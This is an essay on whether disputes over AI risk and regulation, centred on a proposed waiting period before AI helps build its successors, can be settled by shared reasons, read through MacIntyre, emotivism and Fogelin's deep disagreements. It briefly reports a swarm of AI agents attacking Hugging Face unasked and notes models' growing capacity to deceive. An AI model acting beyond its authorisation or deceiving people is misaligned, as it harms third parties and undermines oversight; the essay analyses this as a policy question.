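# Whether disputes over AI risk and regulation can be resolved by shared reasons

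## The disputes over AI policy and what resolving them would mean

People who build, fund, study and govern artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about how dangerous it is and what governments should do about it. Some expect machines more capable than any person within a few years and fear that humanity will lose control of them. Others think that fear is overblown and worry more about losing a race with China, biased hiring software, or jobs. The dispute has been prominent since at least 2023, when researchers and executives signed an open letter asking companies to pause training their largest models for six months. Many participants still hold the views they began with.

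Disputes over AI policy may persist because the sides have few shared reasons, meaning considerations that people on both sides recognize as counting for or against a conclusion, even if they weigh them differently. The sides may also lack a common standard of justification, which is a rule, stated or not, for what counts as adequate support for a claim or a policy. If so, more argument won't help much. But disputes also persist for more ordinary causes, and to tell the cases apart, one has to know who is arguing, what they disagree about, and what would count as resolving the dispute.

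### Who wants what

The people who want AI development slowed include the heads of some AI companies. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, called for a slowdown in September 2026. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed within hours, as VandeHei and Allen reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Both want to limit development but not stop it. Others who want a slowdown think such limits are far too little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown with China, on the view that making the risk very small will take many years. A new campaign group called Irreplaceable wants a halt to all work on frontier models (the most capable of the day), according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats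 set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

The opposing camp wants AI development to be unrestricted. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide to the factions from September 2026, divides this camp into "effective accelerationists", who expect AI to cure diseases and raise living standards, and a "tech right", which adds that the United States must stay ahead of China. The camp's best-known members are the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. They mostly want government to show restraint by relying on voluntary standards and avoiding a large number of separate state laws. President Trump sides with them. In September he and the heads of the main AI companies signed an accord that relies largely on voluntary measures, and he has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

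A third camp, often called AI ethics, puts present harms first. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and others point to mass surveillance, the exploitation of workers, the power of a few large companies, and facial recognition that works worse for some groups. They want these harms addressed now, and some consider talk of extinction a distraction. Gebru, Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell opposed the 2023 letter because they thought it overlooked the misuse of AI already under way, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

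Populists on the left and right also want to slow AI down. Senator Bernie Sanders, on the left, wants an immediate pause until scientists have set safety rules, a permanent ban on superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every domain) and a treaty with China. Steve Bannon, formerly Trump's strategist, appeared at the same Washington conference in September and demanded a slower pace and a national regulator. Unlike Sanders, he would cut China off from American AI. Sanders also has a dispute with Sacks that does not depend on the risk of extinction. Sanders wants the public to own half of the largest AI companies, arguing that they built their systems from humanity's collective knowledge. In remarks carried by NewsX's *'AI Will Curate Reality'*, Sacks answered that government-run AI would become an instrument of censorship and surveillance.

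The last camp expects AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Its best-known members are the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who call AI a "normal" technology. *The Age of AI Anxiety* (Tran, 2025) lists the policies that go with this outlook: wider consumer protection, audits of hiring software for bias, and antitrust law against concentration in the industry.

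The camps do not divide neatly by how likely they think an existential catastrophe is, meaning human extinction or an equally irreversible collapse of human prospects. In this report, "the concerned" are people who put that chance high, and "the skeptics" are people who put it very low. Andreessen and Narayanan are both skeptics, but Andreessen wants almost no regulation, while Narayanan's camp wants antitrust suits. Bannon and Lifland both want AI slowed, but Bannon talks mainly about jobs, child safety and corporate power. People also change positions. Texas Public Radio lists OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with the tech right, and two months later he joined Altman in calling for limits on how capable superintelligence may become. The public is just as hard to place. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing "too fast", an answer that members of at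 least three of the camps could give.

### The waiting rule and the charge of regulatory capture

A single proposal makes the disagreements easier to see. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 30, 2026), Amodei outlines a federal law with five parts: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators working inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and powers to hold back models whose safeguards lag behind their abilities. The speed limit is a waiting period. A company with a significantly more capable frontier model would have to wait before using it to make future frontier models more capable. Amodei suggests a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend substantially.

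Amodei writes that companies have long used AI for small jobs in building the next AI, such as writing code that filters training data. At the other extreme, a model would build its successor, which would build another, with no human intervening or understanding what happens. He writes that models cannot do this yet but may be able to soon, and that letting them would be dangerous. The wait is meant to set a limit somewhere short of that.

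In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons to pace AI development now. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, chiefly because AI was helping to build AI. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, though nobody had asked them to. He fears that a more capable swarm that behaved no better could do catastrophic damage. Extra time would let researchers study the present models, which he calls a gold mine of insight into what goes wrong, and fix the faults before the next models arrive. He thinks a year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wants the limits to be law because, he says, nothing else would bind every company.

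Sacks replied that the plan was "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the established firms it is supposed to restrain. He wrote that risk assessments and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and that small companies with many custom models cannot. He also criticized the proposed cutoff, which would apply the rules to models trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). He pointed out in EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) that this is about a hundredth of the figure for the leading models.

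The objection has force against compulsory audits but much less against the wait. A startup that adapts small models for business customers has no new frontier model to hold back, so the wait would not affect it unless Congress set the threshold very low. The word "capture" also mixes a claim about effects with a suspicion about motives. If the rules would crush small firms, that is a reason to oppose them whatever Amodei wants. His merely wanting to protect Anthropic's lead would be a reason to discount his testimony, but the rules might still be good. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers the suspicion by pointing out that experts with no stake in the companies are just as worried. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion and likewise notes that Anthropic is winning the race, but, unlike Sacks, concludes that the industry should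 not be left to police itself.

Sacks had also replied earlier that companies that want to slow down don't need Washington's permission, as Bolt reported in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). Rodriguez (2026) gives the standard answer in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. A company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to rivals that don't, so each company may want a general slowdown and still refuse to go first.

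### What there is to disagree about

In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan divide the case for slowing down into three claims: companies are close to automating AI research, automating it would be dangerous, and preparing the means to slow it is a good response. A person can accept the first two and reject the third. For the waiting rule, it helps to divide disagreements more finely, into six kinds.

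- Present facts: the case for a wait depends partly on how much AI already speeds up AI research, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, thinks AI's help is much of the reason that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports.
- Forecasts: anyone who thinks a model that builds its own successor is decades away will see little for the wait to prevent.
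- Causes: people who agree on the danger can still differ over what the wait would achieve, and Lifland estimates that it would put off the full automation of AI research by only about two months.
- Definitions: Congress would have to say what makes a model "frontier" and how much better than the last it must be before the clock starts.
- Values: two people who agreed on every consequence of the wait could still differ over whether a lower risk of disaster is worth a later cure for some disease.
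- What counts as evidence: Anthropic has promised to observe a 14-day wait of its own, with safety work exempt, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides which work is exempt, so that its word alone proves little.

In practice these kinds of disagreement overlap. Sacks's complaint about the cutoff concerns a definition, but he makes it because of a causal claim about who would bear the costs. Both may rest on a forecast, since he said in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that worry about AI was "becoming a panic". Moving the cutoff would meet his complaint about startups but would not change the forecast. Conversely, someone persuaded by METR's figures about the pace of research might still oppose the wait, because their objection was always to giving a government agency that much power.

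### Three meanings of "resolved"

A dispute is resolved in the most demanding sense when the sides come to believe the same thing. Sacks would conclude that AI may soon build its own successors and that this is dangerous, or Amodei would conclude that AI won't do this soon or that it isn't dangerous.

Political compromise usually requires agreement only on a rule, not on the reasons for it. The gap over rules may be narrower here than the rhetoric suggests. In October Sacks wrote that some ideas in a safety bill drafted by Anthropic "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Amodei and Sacks might both accept a wait that bound only the largest developers, Amodei because it slowed them and Sacks because it spared everyone else. But a conditional remark on social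 media is far from support for a bill, and even if they agreed on the rule, neither man would have changed his mind about the danger.

In the third sense, resolving a dispute means agreeing on what would settle it. The sides might agree today that a pause should begin if outside evaluators find that a model can do most of a company's research unaided, while still disagreeing about whether any model ever will. Few commitments are this definite. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi complains that Amodei never explains how he would find that out, and wants him to say whether he would favor an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. A plain yes or no would not end their disagreement, but it would show whether they disagree about China or about pausing itself.

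These outcomes depend on shared reasons to different degrees. People can agree on a rule without sharing any reason for it. To agree on what would settle the dispute, they need some common view of what counts as evidence, though not a common conclusion. To reach the same belief by argument, they need reasons that both sides accept as reasons.

### Two errors

A dispute can last for years because nobody yet has the means to settle it, so its length does not show that it can't be resolved. Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to any real extent. He compares studying alignment (getting AI to do what people intend) on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, three years of stalemate over the behavior of powerful AI reveal little about whether the disputants share standards,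 because for most of that time they had hardly anything to apply those standards to. The stalemate would more strongly suggest that they do not share standards if good evidence arrived and nobody changed their position. In September 2026 some people, including Altman, did change their positions.

Agreement can mislead in the same way. To spread Anthropic's safety practices, Amodei says, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a particular practice, and those companies soon take an interest in it. He presents this as a strength, and it may well be one, but a company that copies a practice to win recruits has not necessarily accepted the argument for it. Thezvi adds that applicants may praise the practice to fit in at Anthropic, which gives its rivals a false idea of how much recruits care. Amodei and Jensen Huang, chief executive of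 the chipmaker Nvidia, both signed the September accord, but that does not show that they share a view. According to The New York Times' *How AI risks are deepening divisions across Silicon Valley and Washington*, Huang holds that no company should be asking for more regulation. A better test is whether people keep to an agreement once the pressure behind it has gone, but the accord is less than three months old, so it is too early to tell.

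### Five explanations

There are five main explanations for why the disputes persist. The sides may argue from incommensurable moral premises, meaning that they share no measure for weighing one premise against another. They may lack common standards of evidence, so that one side offers as proof what the other does not count as evidence at all. They may share those standards but still disagree because the evidence is mixed and careful people weigh it differently. Most of the disagreement may be about forecasts, in which case evidence can settle much of it. Finally, interests and group loyalty may hold people to their positions, and they may come up with their reasons afterwards.

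## The view that the sides argue from moral premises with no common measure

Sacks and Amodei could agree on every fact about the waiting rule and still disagree about whether to adopt it. If their moral premises have no common measure, they would then have no shared reasons left to appeal to. The best-known argument that modern moral disputes reach this point is in the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). He called such disputes interminable, meaning that they go on and on with no agreed way of ending them.

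### Three disputes and what they have in common

MacIntyre starts with disputes his readers would know from newspaper editorials, bars and school debates. The first is about war. Pacifists argue that a just war must do more good than harm and must spare civilians, and that nobody fighting a modern war can count on either. Believers in deterrence answer that only a country prepared to fight, even a nuclear war, will have peace. Revolutionaries condemn wars between great powers but defend wars that free oppressed peoples.

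The dispute over abortion also has three sides. One holds that a woman has rights over her own body and that the early embryo is part of it, so she may decide for herself whether to have an abortion. Another applies a version of the Golden Rule: I cannot wish that my mother had aborted me, so I cannot consistently deny others the life I claim for myself. MacIntyre notes that this argument does not commit anyone to making abortion illegal. The third holds that an embryo is an innocent human individual, so killing it is murder and the law should forbid it.

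He gives two opposing arguments about health care and schooling. In the first, justice requires equal opportunity, so the government must provide both services and abolish private schools and private medicine, which let some people buy an unfair share. In the second, freedom means making only the contracts one chooses, so the government must leave doctors and teachers alone and even stop licensing them.

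Each disputant's conclusion follows from its premises, or would with minor repairs. But the premises rely on different kinds of concept: innocence against survival, rights against consistency, equality against liberty. MacIntyre calls them incommensurable, a term he adapts from the philosophy of science. Once the disputants have argued back to their premises, they can only assert them against each other. He thinks moral debate sounds shrill partly for this reason, and partly because people who have no argument that could convince an opponent presumably had none when they made up their own minds.

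The second feature MacIntyre finds in all three disputes is that the disputants still talk as if they were appealing to something beyond themselves. "Because it is your duty" is supposed to give you a reason to act whoever says it, whereas "because I wish it" gives you one only if you love me, fear me or take orders from me. He finds it puzzling that nearly everyone would present moral argument as reasoning if it were only a clash of wills. He suggests that people at least aspire to be rational about moral questions.

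The third feature is that the premises have different historical sources. The pacifist's idea of justice goes back to Aristotle, and the case for deterrence to Machiavelli. The rights in the abortion dispute come from Locke, the consistency test from Kant, and the law against murder from Aquinas. The case for private medicine comes partly from Adam Smith. Modern people have inherited these ideas without the larger bodies of theory and practice they once belonged to.

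Meléndez (2012), in *Macintyre's After Virtue and the Disagreement about Disagreement*, complains that the problem and main thesis of *After Virtue* are both hard to identify. But MacIntyre's wording is clear enough on one point that matters for AI. He writes that *our society* has no established way of deciding between such premises, which leaves open whether another society could have one.

### How moral words outlived their purpose

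MacIntyre thinks Europeans once had a rational way to settle moral disputes. From Aristotle through the Middle Ages, he argues, ethics had three parts: human beings as they happen to be, human beings as they could be if they fulfilled their nature, and the rules and virtues that take them from the first state to the second. Moral rules could then be true or false, much as directions to a place can be. MacIntyre borrows an example from the logician A. N. Prior to show how a fact can support an "ought". If a man is a sea captain, it follows that he ought to do whatever a sea captain ought to do. People who agree on what a sea captain is for can then argue sensibly about whether he is doing his job well.

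In MacIntyre's history, moral philosophy then lost the idea of humanity's true end. Protestant theologians, and some Catholic ones, taught that the fall of man had left reason unable to grasp that end, and the new science stopped looking for purposes in nature. Philosophers such as Hume, Diderot and Kant still believed in keeping promises and acting justly, as their shared Christian past had taught them, and tried to justify these rules from human nature as it actually is. But the rules had existed to correct human nature, so nobody could derive them from it. Hume argued that morality must come from the passions rather than reason, and Kant argued the reverse. In MacIntyre's account, both argued more convincingly against the other's position than for their own.

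If this history is right, words like "duty" and "rights" still sound authoritative but have lost the shared view of human purpose that once justified them. Someone who says that a company ought not to build machines it can't control would once have defended the claim by explaining what human beings are for and how such machines would interfere with that purpose. Today the listener may not agree that human beings have a purpose at all.

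### Emotivism, and what MacIntyre keeps of it

A simpler explanation is that moral arguments have no correct answer. Emotivism is the theory that people use moral judgments only to express feelings or preferences and to produce the same ones in others. The American philosopher C. L. Stevenson, who defended the theory, held that "This is good" means roughly "I approve of this; do so as well."

Stevenson separated disagreement in belief, which is about facts, from disagreement in attitude, which he called disagreement in "interest" in a 1937 paper. Mahon, in *MacIntyre and the Emotivists*, quotes Stevenson's example of two people arguing over a public dole, meaning state payments to the unemployed. Even if they knew everything the dole would do, one might still call it good because he is sympathetic or poor, and the other might call it bad because he is cold or rich. Stevenson thought no rational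 method could settle this remaining disagreement. The sympathetic man might still change his opponent's feelings by movingly describing the suffering of the poor, which would be persuasion rather than proof.

The waiting rule could leave a patient with a fatal disease and the parent of a healthy child in the same position, even if they agreed on all the effects of waiting.

MacIntyre rejects emotivism as a theory of what moral sentences mean, for three reasons. It is circular, because an emotivist who is asked which feeling a moral judgment expresses has to say "moral approval". It treats "I want this" and "this is your duty" as equivalent, although the second is meant not to depend on what the speaker wants. And it confuses what a sentence means with what someone does by uttering it. A schoolmaster who shouts "Seven times seven equals forty-nine!" at a careless boy is venting his anger,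 but the sentence is about arithmetic. Mahon adds an objection from MacIntyre's earlier work. In Stevenson's account, speakers are always trying to change someone else's mind, but people also use moral words alone, such as when deciding whether to enlist in a war or refuse to fight.

MacIntyre thinks, though, that emotivism is largely right about how people now *use* moral words. His favorite evidence comes from Cambridge, where the philosopher G. E. Moore taught in 1903 that goodness was a property one simply perceives. John Maynard Keynes recalled that when Moore's admirers disagreed about what was good, whoever sounded most certain won. Moore gasped in disbelief, and the writer Lytton Strachey fell grimly silent. They believed they were reporting a property, but the stronger will was winning. MacIntyre thinks much public argument now works this way, and Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's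 *Alasdair Chalmers MacIntyre* calls this, in his phrase, a "culture of emotivism". Philosophers still dispute whether moral disagreement is fundamentally a conflict of beliefs or a clash of attitudes, according to Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Disagreement*.

A rough test of whether a stated reason merely disguises a preference is whether the conclusion changes when the reason no longer applies. If Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" only expressed disapproval, sparing small companies would make no difference to him. In October he said that parts of a bill limited to frontier companies could be reasonable, which weakly suggests that the reason had some influence on his position.

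### Four moral premises and the waiting rule

One can give MacIntyre's diagnosis the most favorable test by arguing about Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days from four premises as different in origin as those in *After Virtue*.

The first premise, which has its roots in Locke, is that nobody may impose a grave risk on other people without their consent. A company whose model builds its own successor may be risking everyone's life, and on this view it wrongs them even if no harm results. A 90-day wait gives a public agency the chance to say no. But the wait does not itself obtain anyone's consent, so a person who applied the premise strictly would find the rule much too weak and would want a halt until the public had agreed. The premise can also be used to oppose any wait, because patients who die while a treatment is delayed never agreed to the delay.

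The second premise, that the best policy is the one with the greatest total expected welfare, comes down from Bentham and the utilitarians. Here one can do a sum, with invented numbers. About 60 million people die each year, so about 15 million die in 90 days. Suppose that advanced AI would eventually prevent a tenth of those deaths, and that a single 90-day wait puts this off by the full 90 days. The wait then costs about 1.5 million lives. A catastrophe that killed everyone alive would cost about 8 billion. The wait breaks even if it lowers the chance of that catastrophe by

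1.5 million ÷ 8 billion ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 5,000. Someone who thinks the wait would cut the risk by one in a hundred should be strongly for it. Someone who thinks the whole risk is one in a million should be against it. Counting the future generations who would never be born lowers the break-even point much further, and so favors the wait.

Andreessen's camp would naturally start from the liberty to innovate. People may build and sell what they like unless they harm others, and whoever wants to stop them has to show the harm. A company that has trained a better model has so far hurt nobody, and the rule punishes it for a danger that may never arise. The rule also lets an agency extend the wait, and agencies tend to use such powers. But liberty has never included a right to endanger other people, and people who lost control to machines would have little liberty left. A defender of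 liberty might even prefer this rule to the alternatives, since it restricts one use of a model for two or three months, whereas a licensing system would restrict everything.

The last premise is a view of the human good, and MacIntyre wants to revive arguments based on such views. He holds that people flourish partly through practices such as chess, science or farming, each with its own kind of excellence. A grandmaster who cares only about winning misses what is specific to chess, because he could have won at something else. On this view, AI research that no human directs or understands might still produce results, but the people involved would no longer be practicing a science, and a wait would help them to keep practicing it. An opponent of the wait could say that relieving disease and extending knowledge are central to a good human life, and that a community that deliberately slows both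 has mistaken the means for the end.

MacIntyre would probably not want Congress to settle the matter on this ground, even though it is his own. Menchaca-Bagnulo (2020), in *Desire, Conflict, and Tradition in Ethics in the Conflicts of Modernity*, quotes his later view that the state must not impose any one conception of the human good. A modern state that adopted one would use it to serve its own power and so discredit it. MacIntyre's examples are Franco's Spain and de Valera's Ireland.

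### Whether the premises lack a common measure or only conflict

Two moral claims conflict when no law can satisfy both, which is common and often manageable. They lack a common measure only if nobody has a rational way to decide which should take priority. The four premises fit that description less well than MacIntyre's examples do.

In his dispute over schools, equality supports one side and liberty the other, so a person's premise predicts their verdict. This is mostly not true of the waiting rule, because each of the four premises yields a respectable argument on both sides. Two utilitarians who do the same calculation will disagree about the wait if one puts the reduction in risk at one in a hundred and the other at one in a million, but they are then disagreeing about a probability. A believer in liberty who thinks the danger is real can support the wait without giving up that belief.

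However, the sum is less of a common measure than it looks, because it counts only deaths. As Dallas Baptist University's outline of the book *After Virtue, 3rd edition* puts it, human happiness is too varied for a single calculation, a difficulty that John Stuart Mill already saw. The sum no longer has a unit if it also includes the value of people governing themselves or of scientists understanding their own work.

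People also have little trouble ranking the claims in extreme cases. Few defenders of liberty object to quarantine in a deadly epidemic, and few defenders of consent want to ground every aircraft because one might crash on someone who never agreed to the flight. So each premise yields in some cases. MacIntyre, who thinks the metaphor of "weighing" moral claims is misleading, has a reply. Defenders of liberty accept quarantine because liberty itself excludes harming others, and defenders of consent disregard the risk from aircraft because it is trivial. Each side makes an exception on its own terms, so their agreement does not prove that they share a scale.

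The cases in between test this view best. Suppose everyone accepted that a model left to improve itself had a one in 10,000 chance of killing us all. A defender of consent may well say that no company has the right to take that risk with other people's lives. A defender of liberty may say that the state needs stronger grounds than that before it forbids anyone's work. Neither is mistaken about the facts, so more research on AI would not settle their disagreement. They lack an agreed rule about who has to show what before the state may act. MacIntyre's diagnosis seems right here, although it covers much less of the dispute than he would expect.

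MacIntyre imagines a man who has saved for a small house, his children's college and his parents' medical care, and who thinks rising taxes rob him of what he earned. His opponent thinks that inequality is unjust and that taxes should pay for the needs of the poor. MacIntyre says that while there is enough money for both, the two can vote for the same politicians, and one person may even hold both views. Their principles conflict only when paying for one man's plans takes money from the other's. By the same reasoning, delaying AI by two or three months should cause little moral conflict, and banning it for decades should cause a great deal. Yet people are already fighting bitterly over the short delay. Either they expect it to be extended, or something besides moral principle is causing the fight.

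The dispute between Sanders and Sacks over who should own AI companies looks closer to MacIntyre's model, since one side claims a fair share and the other fears state power. But when Sanders invokes humanity's collective knowledge, he is appealing to what people are owed for their contributions, and the owner of a private company makes the same appeal. Ordinary people in a dispute may share more than the philosophers who build theories out of their positions. MacIntyre noticed that his two taxpayers also both talk about what people *deserve*, although Robert Nozick and John Rawls left desert out of the theories they built from those positions.

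National loyalty is a harder case. *MacIntyre and Hegel on the possibility of resolving philosophical disagreements* (Burns, 2023) discusses a 1984 lecture in which MacIntyre contrasted patriotism with a liberal morality that judges everyone impartially, and held that their central claims cannot both be true. An official who puts Americans first and one who counts Chinese lives equally may well differ over how much risk is worth taking to stay ahead of China. Even here, the moral premise doesn't determine the policy. The patriot can favor a treaty with China because a catastrophe would kill Americans too, and the impartial official can favor an American lead because the alternative seems worse for the world.

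### How one tradition can defeat another

MacIntyre thinks one side can win an argument even when the two sides' premises are incommensurable. He began to explain why in a 1977 essay, *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative, and the Philosophy of Science*, which opens with ordinary people whose beliefs suddenly collapse. In one example, a man who thought that his employers and colleagues valued him highly is fired, and he can no longer trust his reading of the evidence that led him to that belief. *More about MacIntyre* (2006) notes that Hamlet faces the same problem when he returns to the Danish court. MacIntyre writes that the way out is a new narrative that explains both how the person could reasonably have held the old beliefs and how those beliefs could have misled him so badly.

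MacIntyre thought that science advanced in a similar way. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had described rival scientific frameworks, or paradigms, as incommensurable, but MacIntyre denied that they were completely so. For example, he argued that Newton's physics was better than its rivals because it solved problems on which they could make no progress *by their own standards*. Someone who compared the theories without considering that history would have no way to choose between them.

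MacIntyre's *Whose Justice? Which Rationality?* (1988) extends this to moral traditions. Members of rival traditions agree on logic, but that is too little to settle their disputes, since each tradition has its own standards of reasoning. Burns explains that a relativist concludes from this that no tradition can give outsiders a good reason to reject its rivals. MacIntyre disagrees, and in a 2007 prologue to *After Virtue* he describes how one tradition can defeat another without a neutral judge. Its members first have to learn to think as convinced members of the rival tradition would. They then look for a problem that those people regard as important and have failed to solve. If the rival tradition lacks the means to solve it, and only the challengers can explain why it failed, the rival has lost.

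Neither side of the AI dispute has suffered a defeat like that, but we can describe one. A society that lets people innovate freely usually relies on making them pay for the harm they do. That works if the victims can find someone responsible who is able to pay. If a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face did damage that no company could make good, believers in liberty would have to count this as a failure by their own standards, since people's rights would have been violated and nobody could compensate them. They might answer with compulsory insurance. If insurers could price the risk, believers in liberty would have solved the problem within their own tradition. If no insurer would cover it, and every workable remedy turned out to be some form of prior restraint, the defenders of consent could explain the failure by saying that the wrong lay in imposing the risk, so a remedy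 that waits for the harm comes too late.

The argument could also go the other way. Many of the concerned fear that human beings will lose the power to decide their own future. To enforce a long international pause, some authority might have to watch every large computer in the world for decades. If every version of the pause they designed gave a few officials power that nobody could take back, the pause would cause the loss they feared. Believers in liberty could then say that the concerned had misidentified the danger, which was always concentrated power, and that it mattered little whether a machine or a government held it.

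One difficulty with applying the theory here is that MacIntyre's traditions are old and, as Burns stresses, rooted in the ways of life of particular communities. Examples include Thomism and a school of Buddhism. Sacks and Amodei both work in the American technology industry and argue in the same vocabulary of costs, risks and competition. MacIntyre would more likely call them two voices within one confused culture than two traditions.

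The other difficulty is time, since MacIntyre admits that rival traditions can coexist for "very, very long periods" without a decision, and that the members of a defeated tradition may be unable to see that they have lost. Menchaca-Bagnulo reports that, in MacIntyre's later work, a community living with such conflict has to avoid both silencing one party and letting the quarrel destroy any chance of deliberating together. This is sensible advice for Congress, but members would still need another way to decide how to vote.

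### Two objections

The philosopher Jeffrey Stout argued in *Ethics After Babel* (1988) that people can disagree about something only if they agree about a great deal else. Two people with no beliefs in common about killing, pregnancy or the law could not disagree about abortion, because they would be talking about different things. Shared beliefs, such as the belief that torturing children for fun is wrong, are easy to miss because nobody needs to defend them. MacIntyre chose his examples from disputes that had lasted, so they naturally looked endless.

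MacIntyre concedes part of this in a postscript to the second edition, in reply to a different critic. He says that two traditions that recognize each other as rivals must share some features, so one can sometimes appeal to considerations that already matter in both. It is still disputed whether they share enough. In the AI case, the shared part looks fairly large. When Sacks complains that audits would burden small companies, Amodei can recognize that burden as a cost, and the two can argue about thresholds. But their shared beliefs don't settle what to do about a risk of one in 10,000. Stout's point therefore covers most of the argument over the waiting rule, while MacIntyre's still applies to deciding how much risk is too much.

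The second objection is that some moral disputes have ended. Educated people once defended slavery in print and from the pulpit, and today almost nobody does. MacIntyre insists that winning an argument is different from winning power, and he can answer that it took a civil war to free the slaves in the United States. But the war can explain only why slaveholding stopped, not why the descendants of slaveholders now believe it was wrong.

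The arguments of the time fit MacIntyre's account of defeat rather well. In a speech of 1852, Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, asked whether he had to prove that a slave was a man. He said the slaveholders had already admitted it. Virginia's laws punished slaves with death for dozens of crimes, and Southern statutes made it an offense to teach them to read, but nobody passed such laws about cattle. Douglass used his opponents' own practice to show that they could not consistently believe what they said. Slavery therefore counts against the idea that moral disputes never end, and supports MacIntyre's account of how they do. It also bears out his warning about the losers. Being caught in a contradiction did not lead slaveholders in 1852 to give up their slaves, and it was mostly later generations who accepted that Douglass was right.

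## The view that the sides lack common standards of evidence

Frederick Douglass could use the slaveholders' own laws against them, because those laws were evidence of what they believed. People who argue about AI may lack even that much common ground. Amodei points to a swarm of misbehaving agents and argues about where such behavior leads, and a skeptic may answer that this kind of argument isn't evidence. If they don't agree on what counts as evidence, neither can give the other a good reason to change their mind.

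*The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (Fogelin 2005, first published in 1985) makes the best-known case that the sides in some disputes lack common standards of evidence.

### Fogelin's argument

Fogelin, a philosopher at Dartmouth, starts with two people who disagree about the order of their errands. One wants to pick up the fish last, while the other wants to leave the supermarket until last so that the ice cream won't melt. They can argue about the route because they both know the local roads and prefer fresh fish to rotten fish, though neither needs to say so. People who disagree also need common procedures. Baseball fans who disagree about which player hit more triples, for example, can look it up. The record book may be wrong, and a fan can prove that it is, but other fans would be baffled if someone asked why anybody trusts record books at all.

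Fogelin's argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People can argue only against a background of shared beliefs, preferences and procedures.
2. In some disputes, the people involved lack that background.
3. Argument therefore cannot resolve those disputes.

Fogelin supports the claim about background by looking at ordinary insults. Calling a man pig-headed means accusing him of resisting reasons whose force he would admit if he had less at stake, and calling him biased means accusing him of suppressing facts he knows to be relevant. Both charges appeal to common ground, so neither makes sense without it. Fogelin concludes that people who lack a shared background aren't having an argument at all, not even an unfinished one, even if they go on using words like "proof".

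Fogelin calls a dispute a deep disagreement if it arises from a clash of framework propositions, the background commitments that settle what a person will accept as evidence or argument. Neither anger nor stubbornness makes a dispute deep. His main example is racial quotas. Opponents say that quotas help some people who never suffered discrimination and burden others who never gained from it. Supporters say that white people discriminated against black people as a group, so the group has a claim to redress. The two sides may agree on all the history and statistics. But opponents assume that only individuals have moral claims, while supporters assume that groups have them too, and Fogelin admits that he sees no way to decide between these assumptions.

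Fogelin doubts that the sides could bring these assumptions into the open and argue about them directly, because each assumption belongs to a system of beliefs, models and ways of acting that support one another. For example, a person who thinks that a soul enters the embryo at conception usually believes it as part of a religious tradition. Fogelin thinks that only persuasion is left in the end.

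Fogelin's premise about shared background is plausible, but it is harder to find real disputes that lack such a background. His main example is weakened by one of his own footnotes, where he reports that in his experience everyone sees some force in the argument from individual rights, though many see little in the argument from group rights. If so, the two sides share at least one reason and disagree about what outweighs it.

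His claim is also weaker than his conclusion suggests. He says that deep disagreements may be rare, and that argument becomes impossible only to the extent that the two sides lack a shared background. Someone who thinks conservation is impious because the world is about to end may still give useful advice about short-term leases. Similarly, people who disagree about whether AI will take over the world can usually agree about how to test a chatbot.

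### Wittgenstein's hinges

Fogelin credits his thesis to Ludwig Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* (1969), a set of notes that Wittgenstein wrote during part of the last eighteen months of his life. He made the last entry two days before he died and never revised the notes. They respond to G. E. Moore, who had claimed to know for certain, among other things, that "here is one hand" and that the Earth had existed long before he was born.

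Wittgenstein thought that we can doubt some things only if we leave others undoubted. A historian who suspects that a letter is forged can check the ink and the handwriting, but not while also wondering whether the world existed last year. He compared the propositions we leave undoubted to the hinges on which a door turns. He also imagined people who consult an oracle where we would consult a physicist. We could call them wrong, but we would be judging their practice by ours. We could give them reasons, but at some point we would have no more to give and would turn to persuasion, as he says happens when missionaries convert people.

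Wittgenstein's image of a riverbed allows for change more clearly than his image of hinges. In a passage that Wright (2004) discusses in *Hinge Propositions and the Serenity Prayer*, some propositions harden and form a channel through which the others flow, but the channel can shift. Grayling, in *Wittgenstein on Scepticism and Certainty*, finds two views in the notes that are in tension, one about the foundations of our beliefs and the other about how a whole picture of the world can change. Maddy, in *Wittgenstein on Hinges*, doubts that Wittgenstein held the theory of hinges that others have built on his remarks. So what Fogelin calls "Wittgenstein's thesis" is one reading of an unfinished draft.

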